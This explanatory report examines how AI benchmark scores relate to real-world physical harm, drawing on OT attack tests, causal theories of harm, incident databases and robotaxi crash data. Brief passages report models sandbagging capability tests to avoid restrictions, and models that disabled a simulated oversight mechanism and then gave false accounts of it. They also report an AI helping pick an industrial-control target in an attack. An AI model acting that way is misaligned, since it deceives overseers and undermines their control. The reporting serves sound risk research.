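# AI test scores, real-world results and physical harm

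## Test scores, use and physical harm: the terms of the question

Researchers learn what an AI model can do mostly by testing it, and the tests now include tasks with physical stakes, such as diagnosing patients or attacking the computers that run a factory. In October 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton reported a laboratory test in which AI models met all eight attack objectives on industrial equipment and moved a robotic arm, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). OT, or operational technology, means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. *AI in the Breach*, by the security firm Dragos, describes an AI-assisted intrusion at a Mexican water utility in January 2026. That attacker got only as far as a password page and, on the evidence Dragos found, never reached the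 controls.

That contrast raises two questions. The first is whether AI systems are already causing physical harm, and the second is what we can infer about the risk from later systems from the difference between test scores and results in use. People often mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other. For example, they may treat a shortage of recorded injuries as proof that the next generation of systems will be safe, or a rising score as proof that someone has been harmed.

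### From a score to an outcome

A test score describes a model under test conditions, while any physical harm comes from an AI system, meaning a trained model together with its tools, permissions, interface and users. Several steps lead from the score to a recorded harm. A developer turns the tested model into a product, an owner gives the product permission to do things, the product acts or gives advice, a person responds, someone is injured or a machine is damaged, and somebody records it. Any of these steps can fail, and a failure can leave the system either more or less dangerous than the model's score suggested.

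A test score may itself be wrong. Stanford researchers checked nine widely used tests and found invalid questions in all of them, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A model trained on the test questions can also score well from memory. Scores can be too low as well. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes experiments in which models did worse on capability tests after researchers told them that a high score would bring restrictions.

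When a model is turned into a product, web search, memory and control of a computer can make it more capable than the bare model, while filters that block harmful requests can make it less so. Results also depend on the conditions of use. Bengio and colleagues mention that a single pop-up advertisement on a website can derail an entire task, and that code which runs correctly may still need a lot of human work before a real project can use it.

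Whoever installs the product decides what it may affect. Bengio and colleagues distinguish between the criticality of a setting (how important the equipment or process is), the system's access (the channels through which it can affect the world) and its permissions (what it has authority to do). A customer-service chatbot and an agent that manages cloud servers could run on the same model, yet only the agent can start new machines. Permissions can be too broad, but they can also stop the sequence before it has a physical effect. In the Booz Allen test, the models had to wait for human approval before anything physical happened. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, lists two ways things can go wrong when an operator uses AI in a plant: the system's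 model of the industrial process drifts over time, or the AI bypasses a safety process.

The next step is the action or advice, which may be bad. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of the medical questions they were asked. A hostile action can also fail, as it did at the water utility when none of the passwords opened the page.

A person using a model may catch a bad answer, follow it, or ignore a good one. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output without enough scrutiny, makes people more likely to follow a bad answer. This is one reason a model's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well a person does with its help, a result Bengio and colleagues also report. When a system acts by itself, people may not get the chance to step in.

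Bad advice may not injure even a reader who trusts it. A pharmacist may query the dose, or the illness may run the course it would have run anyway. To know whether AI changed anything, one needs the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs without AI.

Records of AI incidents can also overstate or understate physical harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts news stories into incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could have. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) files the Mexican case as an incident because the attacker stole data. The label, which an AI tool generated and the OECD does not present as an official view, is defensible, but anyone who counts such entries to measure physical harm will include a case in which no pump was disrupted. A count could also miss physical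 harm that AI contributed to, and that error is harder to spot. Help Net Security reports that attackers caused pressure loss and flooding at water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states over about six months in 2026. Nobody has publicly attributed those attacks to AI, but that may be because AI played no part or because nobody has discovered its role.

### The main terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. It is much like the theory paper of a driving test, which has the same marking for everyone and involves no driving.

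A *capability demonstration* is evidence that a system can do something under test conditions, even if it has done so only once. *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes a demonstration in which researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Anthropic's model Claude to emulate attacks on a simulated water treatment plant. A demonstration like this shows that something is possible, but not how often it works or whether it would work on a plant that was not built for the test.

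*Reliability* is how consistently a system succeeds at the same kind of task. A car that starts nine mornings out of ten is able to start, but it isn't reliable enough to use as an ambulance.

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length here means the time a skilled human would need for the task, not how long the model runs. On evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues put the best systems at 50% success on software tasks of just over two hours, and at 80% success only on tasks of about 25 minutes. The two-hour figure is useful for judging what a model might be able to do. The 25-minute figure matters more when deciding whether to leave it unsupervised, though even an 80% success rate is far too low for dangerous equipment.

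*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the next best help, such as internet search. A recipe app gives little uplift to a cook with a full shelf of cookbooks, however good its recipes are. Similarly, a model may give a correct and alarming answer about a poison but provide no uplift if a search engine would have found the same answer as quickly.

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology into everyday use, together with the organisational changes this requires. A clinic that buys an electronic records system has the software in a day, then spends the next year retraining staff and redesigning its forms. Cost also slows diffusion. Anthropic built an index of how well today's robots perform the tasks in American jobs. Its *Frontier Red Team* page reports that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks, mostly in limited settings, but compete on cost for just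 0.3% of them.

*Deployed harm* is damage to people, property or institutions that followed when a system acted, or when somebody used it, outside a test. Bengio and colleagues list the case of an AI system that cited a nonexistent reduced fare for bereaved passengers. A traveller suffers deployed harm if they buy a ticket because of such an answer and then can't get the discount. *Physical harm* is narrower and covers only death, bodily injury or illness, and damage to physical property or equipment. A delivery robot that knocks over a cyclist does physical harm. The lost discount doesn't qualify, and neither does the data theft in Mexico. Distress alone doesn't count, but a suicide or an injury that follows from it does. These definitions leave open whether the AI system *caused* the damage, which lawyers and philosophers have their own tests for.

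### Four routes to physical harm

AI can cause physical harm most directly when it controls a machine. If software that steers a car or closes a robot's gripper misjudges the scene, it can cause a collision without any human decision in between. How well a test score predicts such errors depends largely on how closely the test resembles the place where the machine works. Stanford HAI reports that robots reach 89.4% success on RLBench, a set of manipulation tasks in software simulation, but succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. The tasks differ as well as the settings, so the gap can't be attributed to the move out of simulation alone. Even so, the simulated score is weak evidence of how a robot would perform in a real kitchen.

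Harm can also occur when a person acts on a system's output. For instance, a patient might skip a hospital visit after a chatbot describes the symptoms as minor. The system takes no physical action in such cases, and the outcome depends mostly on the person's response, so evidence about the model alone is never enough to assess the harm. One also has to know what people asked, what they believed and what they would have done otherwise.

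AI can also give skill or speed to an attacker who already intends to do damage. Uplift is the right measure for this route, and it doesn't require new techniques. In the Mexican intrusion, Dragos found well-known techniques throughout, but the AI cut the time needed to build the attack tools from days or weeks to hours.

The remaining route is an agent that acts without permission. An AI agent is a system that uses tools and takes actions in pursuit of a goal with little or no human oversight. Suppose a company tells an agent to free up disk space, and the agent deletes a cooling system's settings, which nobody wanted or advised. Permission here means what the owner meant to allow, which can be much less than what the software lets the agent do. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and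 then gave false accounts of what they had done. The tests show that this behaviour is possible, but the instruction was extreme, so they provide little evidence of how often an agent would do the same on an ordinary job.

A single event can combine these routes. The attacker in Mexico had shown no earlier interest in industrial controls, and according to Dragos, Claude identified the server leading towards them as a valuable target. Claude was therefore helping an attacker while also taking some of the initiative.

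### Driving software and language models

People who disagree about AI and physical harm are often thinking of different systems. In the broad sense, "AI" includes driving software, programs that classify X-ray images and the control systems of factory robots. Most of these are narrow systems, each built for one function. General-purpose AI can perform many different tasks. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Someone who says that AI has been killing people for years may be thinking of cars, while someone who says that the danger is still speculative may be thinking of what a terrorist could do with a language model. These claims can both be true because they concern different systems.

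The two kinds of system also produce different evidence. Stanford HAI reports that Waymo, the American driverless-car operator, reached about 450,000 trips a week in 2025, and that its Chinese counterpart Apollo Go completed 11 million fully driverless rides that year. Researchers can count crashes per mile and compare the rate with that of human drivers. Chatbots have no equivalent measure, because their conversations are private, most concern nothing dangerous, and any harm happens later and somewhere else. The safety record of one kind of system is therefore no evidence about the safety of the other.

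A narrow system has a stated use, so a tester can at least try to imitate that use. For general-purpose systems, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses, and that most organisations do not list such misuse systematically. They add that most AI-specific risk management standards predate general-purpose models and were written with narrow systems in mind.

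The line between harms from language models and harms from machines is not perfectly clear, because some newer robots run on models that combine language, vision and movement. They can follow a spoken command such as "clean the kitchen" by carrying out a series of steps in an unfamiliar but controlled room, though Bengio and colleagues note that they still fail with odd-shaped objects and unexpected events. If such robots become common, the two kinds of harm will be harder to tell apart.

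### How strong the models are in late 2026

Careful studies of patients, workers or crimes take months or years, and the models keep changing in the meantime. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks across several operating systems, the best agents' scores had risen from about 12% to 66.3% by the 2026 Stanford HAI report, within six percentage points of human performance. The two-hour time horizon from late 2025 is best treated as a minimum for later systems, since Bengio and colleagues report that the horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019. In one run of the Booz Allen test, published on 6 October 2026, a model went from breaching the network's outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek trade-press account, calls those findings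 preliminary and adds that the firm did not name the two models.

AI progress has been uneven. In 2025 a Google model earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the top model on a clock-reading benchmark read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for humans, according to Stanford HAI.

A finding from 2023 to 2025 that a model failed at some task describes an older system and may no longer hold. How quickly it goes out of date probably depends on why the model failed. If the model lacked knowledge or skill, a newer one may well succeed, but if the failure came from what people asked it or how far they trusted its reply, a better model could produce much the same result.

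## When an AI system counts as the cause of a harm

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a hospital that uses software to look for tumours in brain scans. The software is more accurate than human readers overall, but it sometimes overlooks a tumour that a surgeon could have removed, and a patient with such a tumour dies. The family say that a human reader would probably have caught it. The hospital may accept this and still deny that it harmed the patient, arguing that using the software was the best policy and that the only fair comparison is with what could have happened under that policy.

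The two sides agree on the facts but disagree about what to compare them with. Lawyers, regulators and philosophers face the same problem when they try to decide whether an AI system caused a harm.

### But-for, contributing and legal cause

Lawyers usually begin with the but-for test, asking whether the harm would have happened without the factor in question. If it would have, the factor isn't a but-for cause. A contributing cause is a looser idea, meaning a factor that helped bring about the harm together with others. Legal cause, which American lawyers call proximate cause, is narrower, because a court must decide whether the factor is connected closely enough to the harm for somebody to be held responsible. That usually depends on whether this kind of harm was foreseeable and whether a later event, such as another person's recklessness, broke the connection.

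All three can lead to different conclusions about the same death. Suppose a radiologist has to approve every result, and she approves this one without opening the images. She is exhausted and would have missed the tumour without the software, but a warning from it would have made her look properly. The software's error is a but-for cause of the death if the comparison is with software that worked, but not if the comparison is with no software at all, because the patient would have died either way. Most people would still call the error a contributing cause, alongside the radiologist's failure to look.

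A court could accept all of this and still find that the developer isn't legally responsible, for instance because the manual required a doctor to read every scan. Another court could find that the developer should have expected tired doctors to approve results unread. So "the AI killed him", "the AI made no difference" and "the hospital is to blame" are all defensible descriptions of the same event. Anyone who reports that AI caused a death should state the comparison they are making.

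### Directly or indirectly: the regulators' definitions

Regulators mostly avoid the problem by defining their terms broadly. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. For an AI hazard, the harm need only be plausible. One hazard entry in the OECD monitor concerns an article about AI in banking, in which a chief executive warned of job cuts and attacks on infrastructure. Nothing had gone wrong, as noted in the AI-generated explanation for the label.

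The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, also uses the phrase "directly or indirectly leads to", but sets a higher bar for severity. It defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider of a high-risk system must report such an incident once it has established a causal link with the system, or the reasonable likelihood of one. In draft guidance from September 2025, the European Commission interpreted "indirectly" to include harm from a human decision that the system influenced, such as when a faulty analysis of a medical image leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

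The missed tumour would qualify under either definition, and nobody would first have to work out what the radiologist would have done alone. That makes sense for a reporting duty, since an unnecessary report does much less harm than an unreported defect. But a total of the reports collected under "directly or indirectly" is a count of harms in which AI was involved, and some unknown share of them would have happened without it.

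### Measuring harm against what would have happened

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the but-for idea into a quantity. They start from the most widely accepted philosophical account, on which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. To apply it, an investigator has to name a *default action* for comparison, such as giving a placebo or following standard clinical guidelines. If U stands for how well things go for the person, the harm is

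max(0, U under the default action − U as things turned out),

averaged over the ways things could have gone under the default, given what is known about the actual case. Taking the maximum with zero means that a patient whom the action helped can't cancel out a patient whom it hurt. Help goes into a separate total, the benefit, and expected benefit minus expected harm equals the ordinary difference in expected outcome.

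Their main example is a disease that kills half of the people who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover on their own, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. A trial that recorded only survival would show no difference between them. But treatment 1 kills nobody, so its harm is zero. Half of the people killed by treatment 2 would have recovered without treatment, so its harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

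Treatment 2 makes up for this by saving more of the people who would otherwise have died. Its benefit is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, compared with 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for treatment 1, so both come out 0.3 ahead of no treatment. Richens and colleagues observe that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1. Many AI systems could resemble treatment 2. Driving software that prevents many crashes but causes a few new ones can lower the death rate and still kill somebody who would have lived if a human had been driving. The lower rate doesn't refute the claim that the software caused that person's death.

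This measure needs information that no trial can provide, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. The figure of 0.1 depends on the assumption that treatment 2 kills people regardless of whether they would have recovered without it. The harm would be zero if it killed only patients who would have died anyway, and 0.2 if it killed only patients who would have recovered. Survival rates would be the same in all three cases. Richens and colleagues accept that data alone can't determine the harm, and that the calculation requires a causal model, meaning a set of assumptions about how each variable affects the next.

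The measure is already in use for AI tools that assist experts. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) counts a harm only where the expert would have been right without the tool, and describes a way to choose the tool's settings so that the average harm stays below a limit the user sets. By that standard, the software did not harm the exhausted radiologist's patient, because the radiologist would have missed the tumour anyway. This is the right standard for a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool, though the patient's family might find it hard to accept.

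### Where the formal accounts disagree

A simple comparison with the default fails when something else was about to do the same damage. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that must identify which of two neighbouring camps belongs to a rebel group. It bombs the wrong one and kills the refugees living there. The rebels were about to attack the refugees and would have killed them all. The bomb made no difference on the but-for test, since the refugees would have died without it, but it seems absurd to deny that the drone harmed them.

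Beckers and colleagues solve this with a definition of causation from Halpern's earlier work. The investigator imagines that the action didn't happen but keeps certain other facts as they actually were. The rebels did not kill the refugees, because the bomb killed them first. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the bomb, the refugees live, so the bomb caused their deaths. Richens and colleagues reach the same kind of verdict by counting only the effects that run along chosen causal paths. Here the investigator would count the bomb's direct effect on the refugees and ignore that it also stopped the rebels from killing them.

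The accounts differ more over the default. Richens and colleagues use a default action, while Beckers and colleagues use a default *utility*, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. On their definition, an action harms someone if the person ends up below that level and taking that action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. The default utility is meant to separate harming someone from failing to help them. For example, a diner who doesn't tip leaves the waiter worse off than if they had tipped. Beckers and colleagues call this a harm in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects them.

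The distinction matters for AI systems meant to warn people. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a case in which Google's earthquake alert system for Android phones reportedly underestimated the February 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquake and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The earthquake caused the damage, but whether the alert system also harmed anyone depends on whether people were entitled to expect a warning. They presumably had a stronger claim to one after Google offered the service.

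Beckers and colleagues also give a numerical driving example. A self-driving car detects a stationary vehicle in its path and will hit it in 8 seconds. The car's design allows the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, which is too long, so the car steers into the safety fence and Bob is injured. No injury has a value of 1, the injury from the fence 0.5, and the worse injury from a collision 0. If Bob's default is to arrive unhurt, the car harmed him. But if the only alternative was to do nothing, his outcome would have been 0, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Beckers and colleagues reserve the term *strict harm* for cases without this justification.

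Bob disagrees because he thinks he could have swerved around the vehicle if the car had alerted him. If the model includes this third option and Bob is right about his driving, the case becomes one of strict harm. The formal analysis shows that the dispute is about how well Bob drives. It doesn't settle that question, but evidence can help answer it.

Beckers and colleagues object that on the rival account, nobody who takes the default action can do harm. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the account finds zero harm. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Richens and colleagues treat the default as part of the question, so one can also compare the drug with no treatment and find that it did harm. Having both answers is an advantage, since the patient's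 family probably wants to know whether the drug did harm, while the body that licenses doctors wants to know whether the doctor did.

Richens and colleagues doubt that a single formula for harm can cover every case. In one of their examples, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which prevents a second thief from stealing $2. In another, a bystander shoots a captive to spare him from being tortured to death. The two stories have the same causal structure, yet most people would say the thief harmed Bob but the bystander did not harm the captive. Richens and colleagues conclude that "harm" sometimes means the direct effect of an action and sometimes its overall effect. Beckers and colleagues reply that letting investigators choose which causal paths to count gives them too much freedom to produce the answer they want.

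That worry seems especially serious for AI, where the investigator is often the developer or someone suing it. Still, neither side claims that a causal model can produce a verdict without human judgement. Both methods require investigators to write down the comparison they are using, which would improve on most public arguments about whether AI caused something.

### Effects that nobody can prove in a single case

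For many possible harms there is no detailed causal model, only a statistic showing that people who use some system suffer a certain injury more often than people who don't. The relative risk, RR, is the risk among people exposed to something divided by the risk among people who aren't. If the exposure is really what raises the risk, the share of cases among exposed people that are due to it is

(RR − 1) / RR.

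In a made-up example, ten million people use a health chatbot. Without it, 1 in 10,000 of them would suffer a serious injury each year, perhaps from treating an illness too late, which makes 1,000 injuries. If using the chatbot multiplies the risk by 1.2, there are 1,200 injuries, of which 200 are due to the chatbot. Its share is 200/1,200, or about 17%, which matches the formula's result of 0.2/1.2.

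The 200 people look exactly like the other 1,000. If one of the 1,200 sues and nothing else is known about the case, the chance that the chatbot caused the injury is about 17%. Civil courts in many countries require a claim to be more than 50% likely to be true, and the formula gives a result that high only when RR is above 2. All 1,200 people would therefore lose, though the chatbot injured 200 of them. The rule can also be unfair to defendants. If RR were 2.5, there would be 2,500 injuries, each with a 60% chance of being due to the chatbot, and all 2,500 people could win, including 1,000 who would have been injured anyway.

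Detecting the effect would also take a very large study. With one million users and one million similar non-users, researchers would expect about 120 injuries among the users and 100 among the non-users, a difference that chance could easily produce. With ten million people in each group, they would expect about 1,200 and 1,000, a difference that chance would very rarely produce.

The formula relies on strong assumptions. The two groups must be alike apart from the exposure. If people who are already ill are more likely to use health chatbots, the relative risk will be high even if the chatbot has no effect. The extra cases must also be new, rather than injuries that would have happened later anyway. And the exposure must never prevent a case. Treatment 2 violates this last assumption. Its patients have a 20% risk of death, compared with 50% for the untreated, so the relative risk is 0.4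 and the formula gives a meaningless negative number. Yet under Richens and colleagues' assumptions, the treatment causes half of the deaths among those patients. If an AI system helps some people and hurts others, the formula will understate how many it hurts.

Evidence about a particular person can move the probability far from 17%. A saved conversation in which the chatbot told a patient with chest pain to wait until Monday would raise it, while proof that the patient never read the reply would lower it to almost zero. This is one reason chat logs matter in the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide.

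### What incident databases can show

An effect like the one in the example would rarely appear in an incident database, because a database can only include events that somebody has already connected with AI. The three main public databases differ in how their cases are found.

The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit organisation, indexes "harms or near harms" from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a report, and the database groups news stories about the same event into one numbered incident. By mid-November 2026, incident numbers had reached 1828. Tuovinen's *Death by AI* describes a second collection, the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), as similar but not limited to AI. A third, the OECD monitor, is compiled by software from news articles and listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in September 2026. That is nearly ten times as many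 as in the AI Incident Database, but the ratio does not indicate the amount of harm, because the monitor collects automatically and also counts hazards such as the chief executive's warnings.

Automatic sorting also affects how the monitor handles causation. In one entry, the AI-generated explanation is that attackers used AI to write malicious code that gave them control over industrial systems, and that the use of AI therefore "directly led to significant harm and disruption". That doesn't follow if the attackers could have written the code themselves or bought it. A human editor working from the same news story might make the same mistake, since journalists rarely report what would have happened without the AI. Many titles in the AI Incident Database are more cautiously worded. Atherton, who edits the database, lists a surgical navigation system that "was alleged to have contributed to"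 a patient's stroke, so a count that includes this entry includes an allegation.

Tuovinen searched all three collections in spring 2025 for events that had killed people or nearly had. The largest group, with more than 50 incidents, involved robots, and well over 30 of those were fatal accidents with autonomous vehicles. But Tuovinen found that many of the robots weren't controlled by AI, since industrial robots mostly follow conventional programs and a human surgeon steers a surgical robot. Most of the vehicles were Teslas, and in many cases it was unclear whether Autopilot had been switched on. About 15 more incidents involved military systems, and in almost all of them a person had decided to attack.

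The evidence was weaker where AI had only given information. Most of the reports about dangerous advice from generative AI described what might have happened if someone had followed it. The exception was an anecdotal report about a family who went to hospital after eating poisonous mushrooms, apparently because of an AI-generated foraging guide. Tuovinen also found two suicides in which people suspected that a chatbot had played a part. He presents the survey as tentative, and one person did all the sorting. It is good evidence that AI has contributed to deaths in several ways, but its totals are not a reliable death toll. They include deaths involving robots whose role is unclear, and they probably miss deaths that no journalist connected with AI.

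Incident records are better at showing how harm happens. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hoffmann (2025) drew on more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database to identify six mechanisms, which she checked against a random sample of 200. She requires a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The intentional mechanisms are harm by design, as with weapons or apps that make fake nude images; misuse of a system built for something else; and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm, which results from using a system in a particular setting. Hoffmann allows for several mechanisms operating at once. The missed tumour would be both an AI failure and a failure of oversight, and fixing either might have saved the patient.

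Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to a model's capability, because many of the incidents involve simple, single-purpose systems. If she is right, a rising test score is a poor warning of injury. But her cases came from news reports, which she says over-represent whatever grabs attention, and they don't show how often each kind of system does harm per use. These past incidents show that a system doesn't have to be powerful to hurt people, but not whether more powerful systems will hurt more people.

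The most frequently quoted number from these databases is their growth rate. According to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), reports in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, which would multiply the total by 2.25 over two years. By October 2025, that year's count had passed the count for all of 2024. The growth has continued. The database added 101 incident numbers from August to October 2025, according to an earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025). It added 148 from May to July 2026 and another 210 between then and mid-November.

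Very little of this suggests that physical harm has grown. Booth reports that malicious use, mainly scams and disinformation, grew fastest, rising eightfold from 2022. Autonomous vehicles were among the most common systems before 2023, but since then incidents involving deepfake videos have outnumbered those involving vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Of the 148 incidents from May to July 2026, Atherton placed 18 in a group for machines and safety systems in the physical world. Even that group includes a robotaxi that stopped near oncoming traffic and a delivery robot that crashed into a bus shelter.

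The dates on which incidents enter the database can also mislead. Atherton warns that some of the 148 came from older reporting, and that the database has a cluster of cases from Kosovo largely because he looked for them. The stroke that patients' lawyers or others blamed on the navigation system happened in May 2023 but entered the database three years later. Atherton told Booth that the overall rise partly reflects greater press scrutiny of AI, but also that journalists cover only some incidents and not all of those reach the database. Nobody knows the relative size of these two biases. Mandatory reporting won't capture all the missing incidents soon because, as Booth points out, only the most serious ones meet the thresholds in the EU and California. Researchers at MIT are trying to sort the existing reports more consistently with language models, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026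 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight models with expert reviewers. Better sorting would help in comparing trends between categories, though it can't recover events that were never reported.

Wider use of AI could also explain the increase in incidents. If incidents grew by a factor of 2.25 over two years while use grew by a factor of five, each use became less likely to produce an incident, even though more people were hurt in total. The total would matter to a hospital, and the rate to somebody deciding whether to use the system. The databases record incidents but not use, so the rate can't be calculated from them alone.

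The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. This counts against the idea that journalists have simply become more interested in AI's failures than in its other effects. It isn't evidence that AI has become safer, because the share would also fall if other AI news, such as articles about chip makers' profits, grew faster than reports of incidents. For example, if incident reports doubled while AI news as a whole tripled, the share would fall by a third.

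## Vehicles, robots and weapons

American operators of driverless taxis must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Some also publish how far their cars have driven, so researchers can calculate their injury rates, which incident databases can't provide. Researchers know much less about robots and even less about weapons. Armies hold the records on weapons and mostly keep them secret.

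### How a correct routine added to an injury

Driving software usually works in four steps, which it repeats many times a second. *Perception* turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of nearby objects and tracks each one. *Prediction* estimates where those objects will go. *Planning* chooses a path and a speed, and *control* turns the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. Each step relies on the one before it, so an error in perception can cause an injury even if the car carries out its plan perfectly.

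On 2 October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the collision from reports that Cruise commissioned. The woman was crossing against the signal when oncoming traffic blocked her way, and she stopped in the lane next to the Cruise car. A human driver in a Nissan hit her there, throwing her into the Cruise car's path, and fled.

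The Cruise car's software failed first at prediction and then at perception. Almost five seconds before the car hit the woman, the software had forecast paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them, but it didn't account for that possibility. It stopped tracking her two seconds before impact and afterwards classified her as a pedestrian only intermittently. She entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, about 21 feet ahead, and immediate braking would have avoided any contact. The software didn't command braking until half a second later, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph.

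The car stopped in under two seconds with the woman underneath it. However, the software had wrongly identified a side impact, so about a twentieth of a second later the car began to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph. It was trying to reach a *minimal risk condition*, the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of another crash. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped early only because her body made a wheel slip, which triggered a fault mode. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

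Cruise's investigators found no hardware or software failure. Koopman calls the problem one of *functional insufficiencies*, meaning that a design can work as specified and still be inadequate for the situation. A car like this could pass a test of whether it pulls over after a minor collision. Only a test with a person under the car would reveal the danger, and Cruise staff described the tracking problem in this crash as an "insane hypothetical".

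The investigators also wrote that the accident wouldn't have happened without the Nissan driver. That is true, but an event can have several necessary causes. The car's role in the dragging is clearer. If it had stayed where it was, the woman would not have suffered those further injuries, and the investigators accepted that an attentive human would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving by then. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman's shorter account, argues that requiring their confirmation before the car moved would have prevented the dragging. The woman survived with severe injuries.

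### Waymo's crash rate and the human benchmark

One collision can't show whether driverless cars injure more people than human drivers would, and one company's record is weak evidence about another's. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early crash rates in San Francisco and found a higher rate for Cruise's driverless cars than for Waymo's, though neither company had reported more than about a million driverless miles.

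The best-measured comparison covers only Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares crash rates over 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel against human benchmarks. The team came largely from Waymo, and the study appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The largest reduction it found was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

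The researchers built the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and estimated traffic in the counties where Waymo operates. They included only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo uses, and excluded freeways. They gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, because dense areas have more crashes. They also corrected the injury crash figures for underreporting, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

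Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles. Waymo's mileage covers only its own cars, so the fair comparison is with crashed vehicles per mile, the unit the benchmark uses.

Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. The table shows crashes with any reported injury per million miles, regardless of fault.

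| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All areas | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than the benchmark predicts, about 3 instead of 58. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end collisions than for other types. Of Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes, 88 were rear-end collisions, compared with an expected 169 rear-end collisions. These include human drivers running into the back of a Waymo car, which Waymo's software has a limited ability to prevent.

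The benchmark varies between cities far more than Waymo's rate does, so an error in the benchmark could greatly change the headline percentage. The correction for underreporting is the easiest part to check. Without it, the overall benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. Waymo's method needs no such correction for crashes in which an airbag went off, and Waymo's rate for those was also 82% below the benchmark.

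Another objection is that Waymo collected the evidence about itself. The crash counts come from reports that federal rules require, and Waymo publishes the data behind its calculations. Outsiders can therefore check most of the work, but they have to rely on the company's mileage figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids using mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all driverless operators with the mix for human drivers. Its results for intersection and single-vehicle crashes support the pattern Kusano and colleagues found, although a comparison of proportions can't show that the total number of crashes fell.

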